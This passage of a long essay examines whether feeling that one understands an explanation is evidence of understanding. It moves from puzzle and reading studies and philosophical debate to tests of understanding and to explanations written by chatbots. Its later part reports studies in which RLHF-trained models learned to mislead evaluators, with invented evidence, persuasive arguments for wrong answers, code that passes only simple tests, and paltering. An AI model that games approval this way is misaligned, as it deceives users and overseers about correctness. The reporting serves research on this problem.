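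Insight answers have also been more accurate than analytic ones for anagrams, line drawings and magic tricks, according to *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*. But their accuracy varies enormously. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives results for more than 400 people on three sets of puzzles, including one set of puzzles like "crab, pine, sauce".

| Puzzles | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
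|---|---|---|
| Three-word puzzles, Salvi's team | 94% | 78% |
| Scrambled pictures, Salvi's team | 78% | 42% |
| Three-word puzzles, *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 63% | 38% |
| LocBond puzzles, *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 63% | 34% |
| TriBond puzzles, *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 38% | 19% |

In every row, answers reached by insight were correct more often than answers reached by analysis. But someone who trusted every "aha" would be right 94% of the time on one set of puzzles and 38% of the time on another. The feeling helps people tell which of their answers are more likely to be right, but they can't estimate how likely without knowing how hard the puzzles are.

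Danek and Wiley showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how each one was done. The students rated every solution they proposed from 0 to 100 for how much of an "aha" it had brought, without being told whether it was correct. Of the 1,778 solutions, 37% were correct. Correct solutions had an average rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so a stronger "aha" tended to go with being right. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions were rated higher than the average correct one.

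That is also 37%, but it doesn't mean that 37% of strong "aha" experiences were false. Suppose that half of the 654 correct solutions had ratings above the average for correct solutions, a figure that Danek and Wiley don't report. Then 327 correct solutions and 417 wrong ones would have come with a strong "aha". The experience would have raised a student's chances of being right from 37% to 44%, so she would still probably have been wrong.

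The students were also overconfident, by about 23 points on average. Danek and Wiley had encouraged them to offer ideas they weren't sure of, which probably increased the number of wrong solutions but doesn't explain why so many of them felt right.

Janet Metcalfe had found something similar in 1986, when she asked people to keep reporting how close they felt to a solution as they worked. As Danek and Wiley describe her results, the feeling rose suddenly before 76% of the correct solutions, but also before 52% of the wrong ones. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, add that her participants often gave a plausible wrong answer while feeling very close to the right one.

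### Solving a puzzle and accepting an explanation

We can't assume the 94% figure holds for explanations that people read. Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* points out that Salvi's puzzles had clear right and wrong answers, and that the results may not hold for complex problems. People solving puzzles also find the answers themselves, while readers of an explanation are given them.

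Someone who thinks of "apple" can check it against all three clues in a second or two, and what she feels may come partly from that check. A reader who is told that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun has no such clues, and she won't notice the problem unless she happens to remember that the seasons are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere.

Someone who tries to solve a problem without the necessary knowledge will usually find no answer, and so feel no misleading "aha", but someone reading an explanation is given the answer whatever she knows. The writer's choice of words, order or examples can also make a weak explanation more convincing, just as the irrelevant anagrams made false statements more convincing.

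The puzzle studies also measure whether an answer is right, which is different from whether someone understands an explanation. Once someone has found "apple", there is nothing more to understand, but a reader of an explanation can have the right answer and still not understand, like the driver with the bad ignition switch.

The magic tricks are the closest of these tasks to explanation, because the students had to say how something had happened, and a wrong account could be plausible. False insights were also especially common with the tricks. That comparison is only suggestive, since the tricks were harder than most of the word puzzles.

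### Trout's case against the feeling

Something counts as evidence for a claim if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false, even if it isn't reliable. Metcalfe's sudden jumps were about one and a half times as common before correct solutions as before wrong ones, so they were weak evidence of a correct solution.

The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks that the feeling of understanding has been wrong more often than right. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, but that people still use it to decide which explanations to accept. Ptolemy was satisfied that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe, and Galen that black bile caused melancholy. Trout grants that the feeling has also accompanied very secure explanations, such as Darwin's.

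Trout blames two biases: overconfidence and hindsight, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. A reader who knows that a bank collapsed may find almost any account of the collapse convincing, because the ending now seems inevitable. Trout says the feeling would be a useful sign only if it correlated positively with accuracy, and he argues that it doesn't.

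This last claim is too strong. The feeling correlated positively with correct answers in the insight studies and with comprehension in the reading studies. Even the untrained participants in the neuroscience experiment preferred the good explanations.

Trout's argument also has a gap. Overconfidence is poor calibration, and a badly overconfident person can still rank explanations perfectly, like the reader who predicted 20 points too many for every text. Evidence of overconfidence therefore can't show that the correlation is missing. The stories of Ptolemy and Galen can't show this either, because they establish that the feeling sometimes fails but not how often.

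Ylikoski objects instead that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations and relies on evidence of a general bias towards overconfidence, which some psychologists think is partly a product of how researchers measured it. He prefers to base the case on the illusion of explanatory depth, which concerns explanations specifically. He concludes, more mildly, that the feeling is a fallible indicator of understanding, and he sees no reason to give up the notion of understanding.

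### Skill, and what de Regt defends

de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, took Trout to be dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge, or even dangerous to it, and set out to defend it. But what he defends is the intelligibility of theories to skilled scientists, not the feeling. Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, replied that de Regt had misread him, because he had distinguished genuine understanding from its counterfeit. He also argued that de Regt's emphasis on skill and intelligibility obscures what a scientific explanation is.

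Both hold that a person can have the feeling without understanding anything. They disagree mainly about whether a good explanation needs only to be accurate or must also be something that scientists can work with, and no correlation between ratings and test scores will settle that.

The reading experiments give de Regt some indirect support. Readers generally judged their own understanding more accurately after trying to do something with a text, such as summarising it from memory, than after merely reading it. This suggests that success in using an idea is a better sign of understanding than how clear the idea seems. Trout could accept this, provided the idea is also accurate.

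### Grimm's conditions

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, thinks Trout has picked his examples unfairly. The errors of alchemists and astrologers don't show that everyone's sense of understanding is unreliable, just as the poor sight of people with cataracts doesn't show that human eyesight is unreliable. Even Ptolemy must have been right about many everyday things, such as why a fire wouldn't catch or why a horse was limping.

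Grimm also cites experiments in which people worked out causes for themselves. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed young children a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects went into it. Children as young as two quickly worked out which objects set it off. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues asked adults which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds. The adults did well by watching the aliens' thoughts, and much better when they could change a thought and see what happened.

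Grimm points out that both experiments used situations about which nobody had prior beliefs. Ptolemy, by contrast, was convinced that the Earth stood still, so he never seriously considered an explanation in which it moved, however well that explanation fitted the planets' movements. Grimm concludes that our capacity to grasp what depends on what is only *conditionally* reliable. It works well when a person's background beliefs are true, when the data are good and varied, and when the person handles the data with care. To illustrate carelessness, he imagines a researcher who sees a hundred people recover from colds within a week of taking a new remedy and credits the remedy without checking how long colds last without it.

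The evidence fits his view fairly well, since only the experts in the neuroscience experiment saw through the irrelevant remarks. But the experiments with children and aliens support him less than he suggests, because they measured whether people found the right cause, not how strongly they felt that they understood. People might be excellent at finding causes and still feel just as sure when they get one wrong.

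Another difficulty with using Grimm's account is that a person who has the feeling can't tell whether most of the conditions are met. Ptolemy couldn't tell from his satisfaction that his beliefs about the Earth were false, since those beliefs were part of what made his explanation satisfying. He would have needed some other way to check them. The account can help an outsider judge when to trust someone's feeling of understanding, but it is little help to the person who has the feeling.

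### Illusions among scientists

Ylikoski doubts that knowing their subjects and collecting data carefully ensures that scientists meet Grimm's conditions. Journals give authors guidance on presenting methods and data but not explanations, which often appear only vaguely in the discussion at the end. A scientist also depends on colleagues in other fields, and she can't judge from her own feeling of understanding whether they understand what they are talking about.

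Ylikoski suggests several ways scientists could go wrong. They may assume they understand something familiar, because only surprises seem to need explaining. They may gather facts about how an event came about without asking which of those facts made the difference. Or they may be so confident that a hypothesis is true that they overrate how much it explains. He offers these as hypotheses for psychologists to test, so they suggest where to look for illusions of understanding in science but don't show how common those illusions are.

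His remedies don't rely on the feeling. One is to write an explanation out as an argument with every assumption stated, so that others can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Another is to ask for a contrast. The distance theory seems to answer "Why is it warm in July?" because the question is vague, but it can't explain why it is warm in July in London and not in Sydney, since both cities are about the same distance from the sun.

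### Which claims can be true together

Most of what these philosophers say about the feeling is compatible. The feeling can be weak evidence of understanding even if, as Trout, de Regt and Ylikoski all hold, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. People can be overconfident and still do better than chance at ranking how well they understand different things. Grimm's conditions help to explain how the same feeling could mislead Ptolemy about the planets but guide him well about horses. Only Trout's claim that the feeling does not correlate with accuracy at all has to be rejected. His disagreement with de Regt about what makes an explanation good remains unresolved.

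How strongly the feeling counts as evidence also depends on who is doing the explaining. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the explanations a reader meets are sound, and that sound explanations make sense to 90% of readers and unsound ones to 60%. Of the explanations that make sense to her, 60% will be sound, so the feeling is some evidence of soundness. Now suppose that people who write unsound explanations revise them until they also make sense to 90% of readers. Only half of the explanations that make sense to her will then be sound, the same share as among all those she meets, so the feeling will no longer be evidence of soundness.

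## Tests that show whether someone has understood

A judge who can't rely on a reader's feeling of understanding can ask her to demonstrate that she understands. This approach rests on the view that understanding is a set of abilities. Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) defend a strong version of that view in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They point out that teachers usually judge a student's understanding by how she does on questions and exercises, rather than by inspecting what goes on in her head.

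Khalifa, who treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, would not go that far. An examiner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she would set much the same tasks either way. Her practical problem is that people can fake any single ability, or have it and fail to show it.

### Five tests of one explanation

Suppose a student has read a correct explanation of the seasons. An examiner could test her in five ways.

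| Task | What the examiner asks | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the explanation | Why is London warmer in July than in January? Use your own words. | In July the northern half of the Earth leans towards the Sun, so London gets steeper sunlight and longer days |
| Predict a new case | Which city has more daylight in June, Oslo or Rome? | Oslo, because it is further north |
| Say what would change | What if the axis leaned by 45 degrees instead of about 23? | Summers would be hotter and winters colder, and at midsummer the Sun would not set in Milan |
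| Find a planted error | What is wrong with "In June the north leans towards the Sun, which warms it by bringing it closer"? | The lean changes the distance by a few thousand kilometres in 150 million; the angle of the light and the length of the day do the warming |
| Apply the idea elsewhere | Why do German winegrowers like steep, south-facing slopes? | Sunlight strikes the slope more directly, so each square metre gets more of it |

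Restating an explanation shows whether the student has all its parts and can connect them. A tight word limit makes this harder, because the student has to decide what matters. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2020), in *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension*, asked students to summarise a mathematical proof in 40 words. Experts who compared the summaries favoured those that gave the proof's logical structure and the way it reached a contradiction. A student can still bluff by writing "leaning" for "tilted" and "rays" for "sunlight" without being able to picture what the words describe. Conversely, a nine-year-old who writes a hopeless paragraph may be able to show exactly what happens with a torch and an orange.

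Rewording the text won't help a student predict a new case, but the examiner has to choose the case carefully. Asking whether London will be warm next July is no use, because a student who thinks the seasons depend on Earth's distance from the Sun will also say yes. It is better to ask whether Oslo or Rome has longer days in July, since the distance theory gives no reason for them to differ. Even then, a student may remember the light evenings from a holiday in Norway, and one who guesses will be right half the time. A student who understands how Earth's tilt causes the seasons may also predict wrongly. She might expect London's hottest weather around 21 June, when the Sun is highest, but it usually comes a few weeks later because land and sea take time to warm up.

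To test whether the student knows what the seasons depend on, we can ask her what would change if the Earth's tilt were different. De Regt applies a similar test to scientists. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, he takes accurate qualitative predictions, made without precise calculation, as a hallmark of understanding. The student needs no formula to see that a greater tilt means colder winters, but she could reach that answer with a crude rule, "more tilt, more seasons", without knowing why it holds. The part about Milan is harder to answer by rule because she has to picture the tilted globe as it turns. Some people who understand the seasons will fail this part because they are bad at picturing things in three dimensions. A climate scientist may decline to answer, since a different tilt would also change the ice sheets and ocean currents.

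The planted error is tempting because the sentence starts with the correct cause and then returns to the distance theory. A student who finds it can use what she knows to challenge a text that sounds right. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) lists the ability to challenge claims, and reject them if necessary, separately from the ability to explain them. But a student who objects to every other sentence will eventually hit the error, so the examiner should ask for a correction and include some passages with no errors. People who understand also miss errors, because they read quickly, trust the author or silently correct the sentence. The examiner can prevent this by telling them there is an error, but then she won't learn whether they would have noticed it on their own.

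The vineyard question applies the idea outside astronomy. If the student has never thought about hillsides, a good answer is strong evidence that she understands, because she has to work out for herself what a slope has in common with a leaning hemisphere. If she grew up among vineyards, she may only be repeating what her parents told her. A bad answer is weaker evidence that she doesn't understand, because she may know nothing about grapes or not realise that the question has anything to do with the seasons.

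### Predicting an AI's decisions

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems often test understanding only by prediction. In a *forward simulation* test, someone who has studied explanations of a system predicts its decisions on new cases. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave such a test to 200 people with university degrees to find out whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more correct (their term for faithful).

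Participants saw a wiggly line on a graph and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. Each line's class depended on whether it contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that took up 15% of its length. The rest of the line varied randomly and had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people couldn't easily pick out the important one by eye. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlighted the stretch of line behind the decision but didn't show which feature of that stretch mattered.

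The researchers used no real AI, so they could control exactly how correct the explanations were. For one group, the highlighted area covered the right stretch completely. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Each person made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Someone who guessed would be right about half the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

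| Correctness of explanations | People | Mean accuracy on the test | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The result at 85% was inconclusive because true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points lower to 2 points higher than at 100%. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, since people in both groups were close to guessing.

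Scores within the first group were split, which the averages don't show. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many of the others did little better than chance. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 15. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less. At full correctness, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the lowest level of correctness, 37% (about 18 of 48 people) still agreed, although only two people in that group could name the rule and none could predict the AI reliably.

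Self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, at between .28 and .43 depending on the question. When explanations were less correct, the correlations were mostly close to zero. Users of real systems usually can't check how faithful the explanations are, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

The researchers also found that people who could predict the AI often couldn't explain it. Of the 23 people who predicted well at full correctness, only 12 named the right rule, while nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Luck can't account for the scores of these 11 people, because someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule, or learned the rule but been unable to put it into words. One written question can't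 show which.

An examiner who set only the prediction test would pass all 23 people who predicted accurately. If a pass is meant to show that someone knows the AI's rule, up to 11 of them could have passed wrongly. An examiner who set only the written question would fail those 11 and pass 14 people, two of whom predicted less well. Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who works alongside the system may only need to predict what it will do, but someone who has to decide whether its rule is fair must know the rule.

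The written answers weren't fully reliable either. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the rule got fewer than 16 test cases right. The misplaced heatmap may have misled them during the test, but whoever coded the answers may also have credited people who briefly mentioned "peaks" without grasping the rule.

The study shows that a good score on one test can't substitute for a good score on the other. It doesn't show how often people who know a real system well can predict it without being able to explain it. The comparisons with self-ratings and written answers were exploratory, and the median participant spent only about 12 minutes on an artificial task with one simple rule.

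### Comprehension tests for proofs

Mathematics lecturers teach largely by presenting proofs, but they rarely test whether students understand them, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. Mejia Ramos's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, a description of a related project, makes the same complaint and adds that even mathematics majors have great difficulty learning from the proofs in their lectures and textbooks.

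*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) sets out what a test of proof comprehension should cover. Some questions are about what a single statement means, what logical role it plays and how it follows from earlier ones. Others are about the main ideas of the whole proof, how it divides into parts, what method it uses and how it applies to a particular example. A student who follows every line can still be unable to answer the questions about the whole proof.

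Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a convenient example. Suppose someone had a complete list of the primes, multiplied them all together, and added 1 to get M. Dividing M by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so M's prime factors can't be on the list, and the list wasn't complete.

If an examiner asks what M is, a student can copy the formula from the page. To catch this, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest giving the student a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail. For example, the examiner might add 2 instead of 1 to the product of the listed primes. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, M becomes 32, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list. A student who can explain this understands why the proof adds 1.

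In the project on Grantome, researchers wanted tests that are quick to mark, so they began by interviewing a small number of students about open-ended questions on three proofs. They used the responses to write multiple-choice versions, and between 152 and 201 students took the test for each proof. A lecturer at Edinburgh used the same model to write questions for a third-year course. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) reports that students found them quite hard and scored about 75% on average. That average doesn't show how many students understood the proofs, because most students may have missed a few questions, or some may have missed nearly all the difficult ones.

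Such tests have also disappointed people who try to write clearer proofs. Fuller and colleagues tried proofs with a more explicit structure, and Weber and colleagues tried proofs that work through a typical example, but neither team could show that students understood these versions better. Perhaps the new formats don't help, or a short test can't detect a small benefit. Either way, an author who finds her new version clearer can't assume that her students will understand more.

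### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

A proof examiner knows what the student is supposed to understand, but *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn ideas that nobody had yet put into words. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human examples, became much stronger than any human player. The researchers searched its neural network for *concepts*, which they define as useful units of knowledge that it could pass on.

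Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse one from the same position. At each step t, the network has some internal activity, which the researchers write as a list of numbers: z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the worse one. They then search for a third list, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

and keeps the total size of v's entries as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. If the method works, v picks out something that AlphaZero is trying to achieve in the better line. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games seemed to contain already.

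Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles that called for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
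|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The final puzzles were new, so they couldn't have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's moves.

The grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts, though. After seeing a series of strange solutions, a grandmaster might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a similar problem by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and found that it learned more from the concept examples. They made no such comparison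 for the grandmasters. The study had only four players and a handful of puzzles for each concept, so it shows that such teaching may be possible, but not how well it works.

The scoring was also strict, since only AlphaZero's own move counted. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes grandmasters who mentioned the right move but chose another. They got no credit, even though they had partly understood the puzzle.

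Asking the players to restate the concepts would hardly have been fairer, because even the researchers found them difficult to describe without oversimplifying. A what-if question might have worked better. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, lets a black pawn chase it away and retreats to the square that the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still at home. A player who can say what the pawn's position changes has understood more than one who has only found the bishop move. The researchers suggest letting future players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

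### A common test for people and machines

Barman and colleagues want to measure understanding the same way in people and AI systems. Their proposed Scientific Understanding Benchmark has three levels. At the lowest, someone can answer *what* questions, such as what the charge of the electron is. At the next, she can answer *why* questions, such as why charge is conserved. At the highest, she can say what would happen in other circumstances, such as how a weight bouncing on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer or broke. Scores would show degrees of understanding, so a student who can explain a phenomenon but can't answer what-if questions would get some credit.

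Scientists in each field would write the questions, and independent experts would oversee the whole collection and keep the answers off the internet where possible. The 2024 paper contains a plan for the benchmark but no results. In November 2025, de Regt was still exploring a common measure for people and machines, according to Middlebrooks in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

The benchmark could also test teachers. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed that an AI understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a person so well that a referee can't tell the AI's explanations from the person's. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would give the student different questions before and after the lesson, and test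 the teacher separately. The grandmasters took a test of roughly this form. Because such studies take a lot of people's time, some researchers now use language models as simulated readers, and some teachers let AI systems interview their students.

Barman and colleagues admit that it is hard to say how many correct answers are enough. Under their plan, the same score may also mean different things for different test-takers. An examiner who asks a student ten questions assumes that the student would do about as well on hundreds of others, which is reasonable because few students could memorise that many answers. A language model's training data may include thousands of similar questions, so ten correct answers from it are weaker evidence that it could handle a new one. An examiner could compensate by writing unfamiliar questions, but she would have to know what was in the training data.

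## Explanations written by machines to satisfy people

Most people who ask a chatbot for an explanation never test themselves on it. They read the answer, it makes sense, and they act on it. This is riskier the clearer the chatbot's wrong explanations seem, and its developers can accidentally make them seem clearer.

### What a clear explanation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should change someone's mind. In its odds form, with C for a correct explanation, W for a wrong one and "clear" for one that the reader finds clear, the rule is:

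P(C | clear) / P(W | clear) = P(C) / P(W) × P(clear | C) / P(clear | W)

The left side is the odds that a clear explanation is correct. The first term on the right is the odds that any explanation is correct, regardless of clarity. The fraction after it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often correct explanations seem clear divided by how often wrong ones do. If the ratio is 1, clarity is not evidence of correctness.

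Suppose 70% of a chatbot's explanations are correct, and readers find 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones clear. The starting odds that an explanation is correct are 7 to 3, and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that a clear explanation is correct are 14 to 3, or 82%. If training then makes 75% of the wrong ones seem clear, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and the probability to about 71%.

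| Out of 1,000 explanations | 40% of wrong ones seem clear | 75% of wrong ones seem clear |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 560 | 560 |
| Wrong and clear | 120 | 225 |
| Chance that a clear one is correct | 82% | 71% |
| Chance that an unclear one is correct | 44% | 65% |

A reader who finds an explanation clear can now be 71% sure it is right, but she could have been 70% sure without reading it. She also can no longer treat a lack of clarity as a warning, because unclear explanations used to be wrong more often than not and are now probably right.

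Training may also make more of the explanations correct. If 90% are correct and the other figures stay the same, an explanation that feels clear to her is right about 91% of the time. She is much better off than before because the chatbot is right more often. Her feeling that an explanation is clear raises the chance that it is correct by less than one percentage point.

### Training on human ratings

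Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which usually works like this:

1. People rate the model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them.
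4. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and steps 3 and 4 repeat many times.

The first step can select for clarity, because raters can only mark down errors they notice. For example, a rater might compare two versions of the claim that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, one clumsy and one well written. She will mark both down if she knows why the claim is wrong, but otherwise she will prefer the well-written one, and her choice will train the reward model to score good writing highly. The last step then makes such writing more common in both right and wrong answers. The result can resemble what Nguyen's manipulator produces, even though nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

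So training on ratings should make answers more accurate where raters can catch the errors, and make wrong answers more convincing where they can't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for the second effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available to them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

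| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of people's ratings of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas before training it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

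The programs are an exception to the idea that training favours clarity, because they became harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code fell back on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. Training strengthened whatever got an output past the evaluators, which was a smooth argument in an essay and, in part, hard-to-read code in a program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used general chatbot preferences, with a newer model and the full passages, and the model's accuracy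 rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other settings, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers. But the model that fooled them was trained in conditions where being right was nearly impossible and sounding right was still rewarded, so we can't tell from the study how often ordinary training has this effect. The two results fit the account above fairly well. When the source of the reward could check answers against the passage, the model became more accurate.

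*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Paltering is especially hard to catch by checking facts, because every sentence may be true.

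### Explanations of wrong answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has to judge the answer largely by its explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated that situation with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from an AI system, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

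One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of four kinds of text: the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
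| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more favourable to both. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and acceptance of correct ones by about 14, while the traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged wrong answers only about a hundred times, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance.

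The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written these afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The published figures imply that 51% of the one-sided arguments they found helpful accompanied correct answers, compared with 47% of those they found unhelpful. Whether they found an argument helpful was therefore almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, much as in the second column of the invented example.

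*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on explanations that argue for something false. In it, 589 people rated how true statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, read feedback from an AI system, and rated the statements again. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by about 1.7 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.7.

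Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when an explanation confirms their view. The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the ones that ranked best on relevance and lack of repetition. The explanations people saw therefore weren't typical output, although anyone spreading false stories could select them in the same way.

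### Satisfaction and performance

Palod et al. and Danry et al. could both compare people's judgements with the truth, so they measured a kind of performance, but neither tested whether anyone understood why an answer was right. Many other studies collect only opinions.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions, with and without an accompanying text by a recent language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The ratings rose most among those who had seen the fewest such charts. These people may have had the most to learn, but they were probably also the least able to notice a mistake in the text. Nobody in the study had to predict a decision or answer a question about the system, so we can't determine from the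 ratings whether the text improved their understanding. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants reported understanding a system they couldn't predict, which is a reason not to assume that it did.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both people's satisfaction with explanations and their understanding, and found a large gap between the two. In the study, 189 Americans chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got no explanation, another got an explanation with useful new information, and the third got one that told them nothing new. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

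People who read useful explanations made smaller errors than people who read empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. People who read empty explanations did no better than people who read none. Yet people rated both kinds of explanation about equally satisfying, so a developer who chose between them by asking users would have had no reason to prefer the useful ones. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves, so the experiment concerns how people rate explanations, not how well machines write them.

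Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a similar test of machine-written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Earlier work had rated such explanations highly for being plausible, coherent and comprehensible, but they did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, readers judged the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time when they had the relevant numbers, and 39.2% of the time when they also had an explanation of those numbers. Readers reported more confidence when they had more text, even if the text was uninformative. When the forecasting system received abnormal data, explanations seemed to make readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable.

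But these "readers" were language models standing in for people, so the study measured the models' performance rather than human performance. People might have read the same explanations more or less carefully.

### When explanations help

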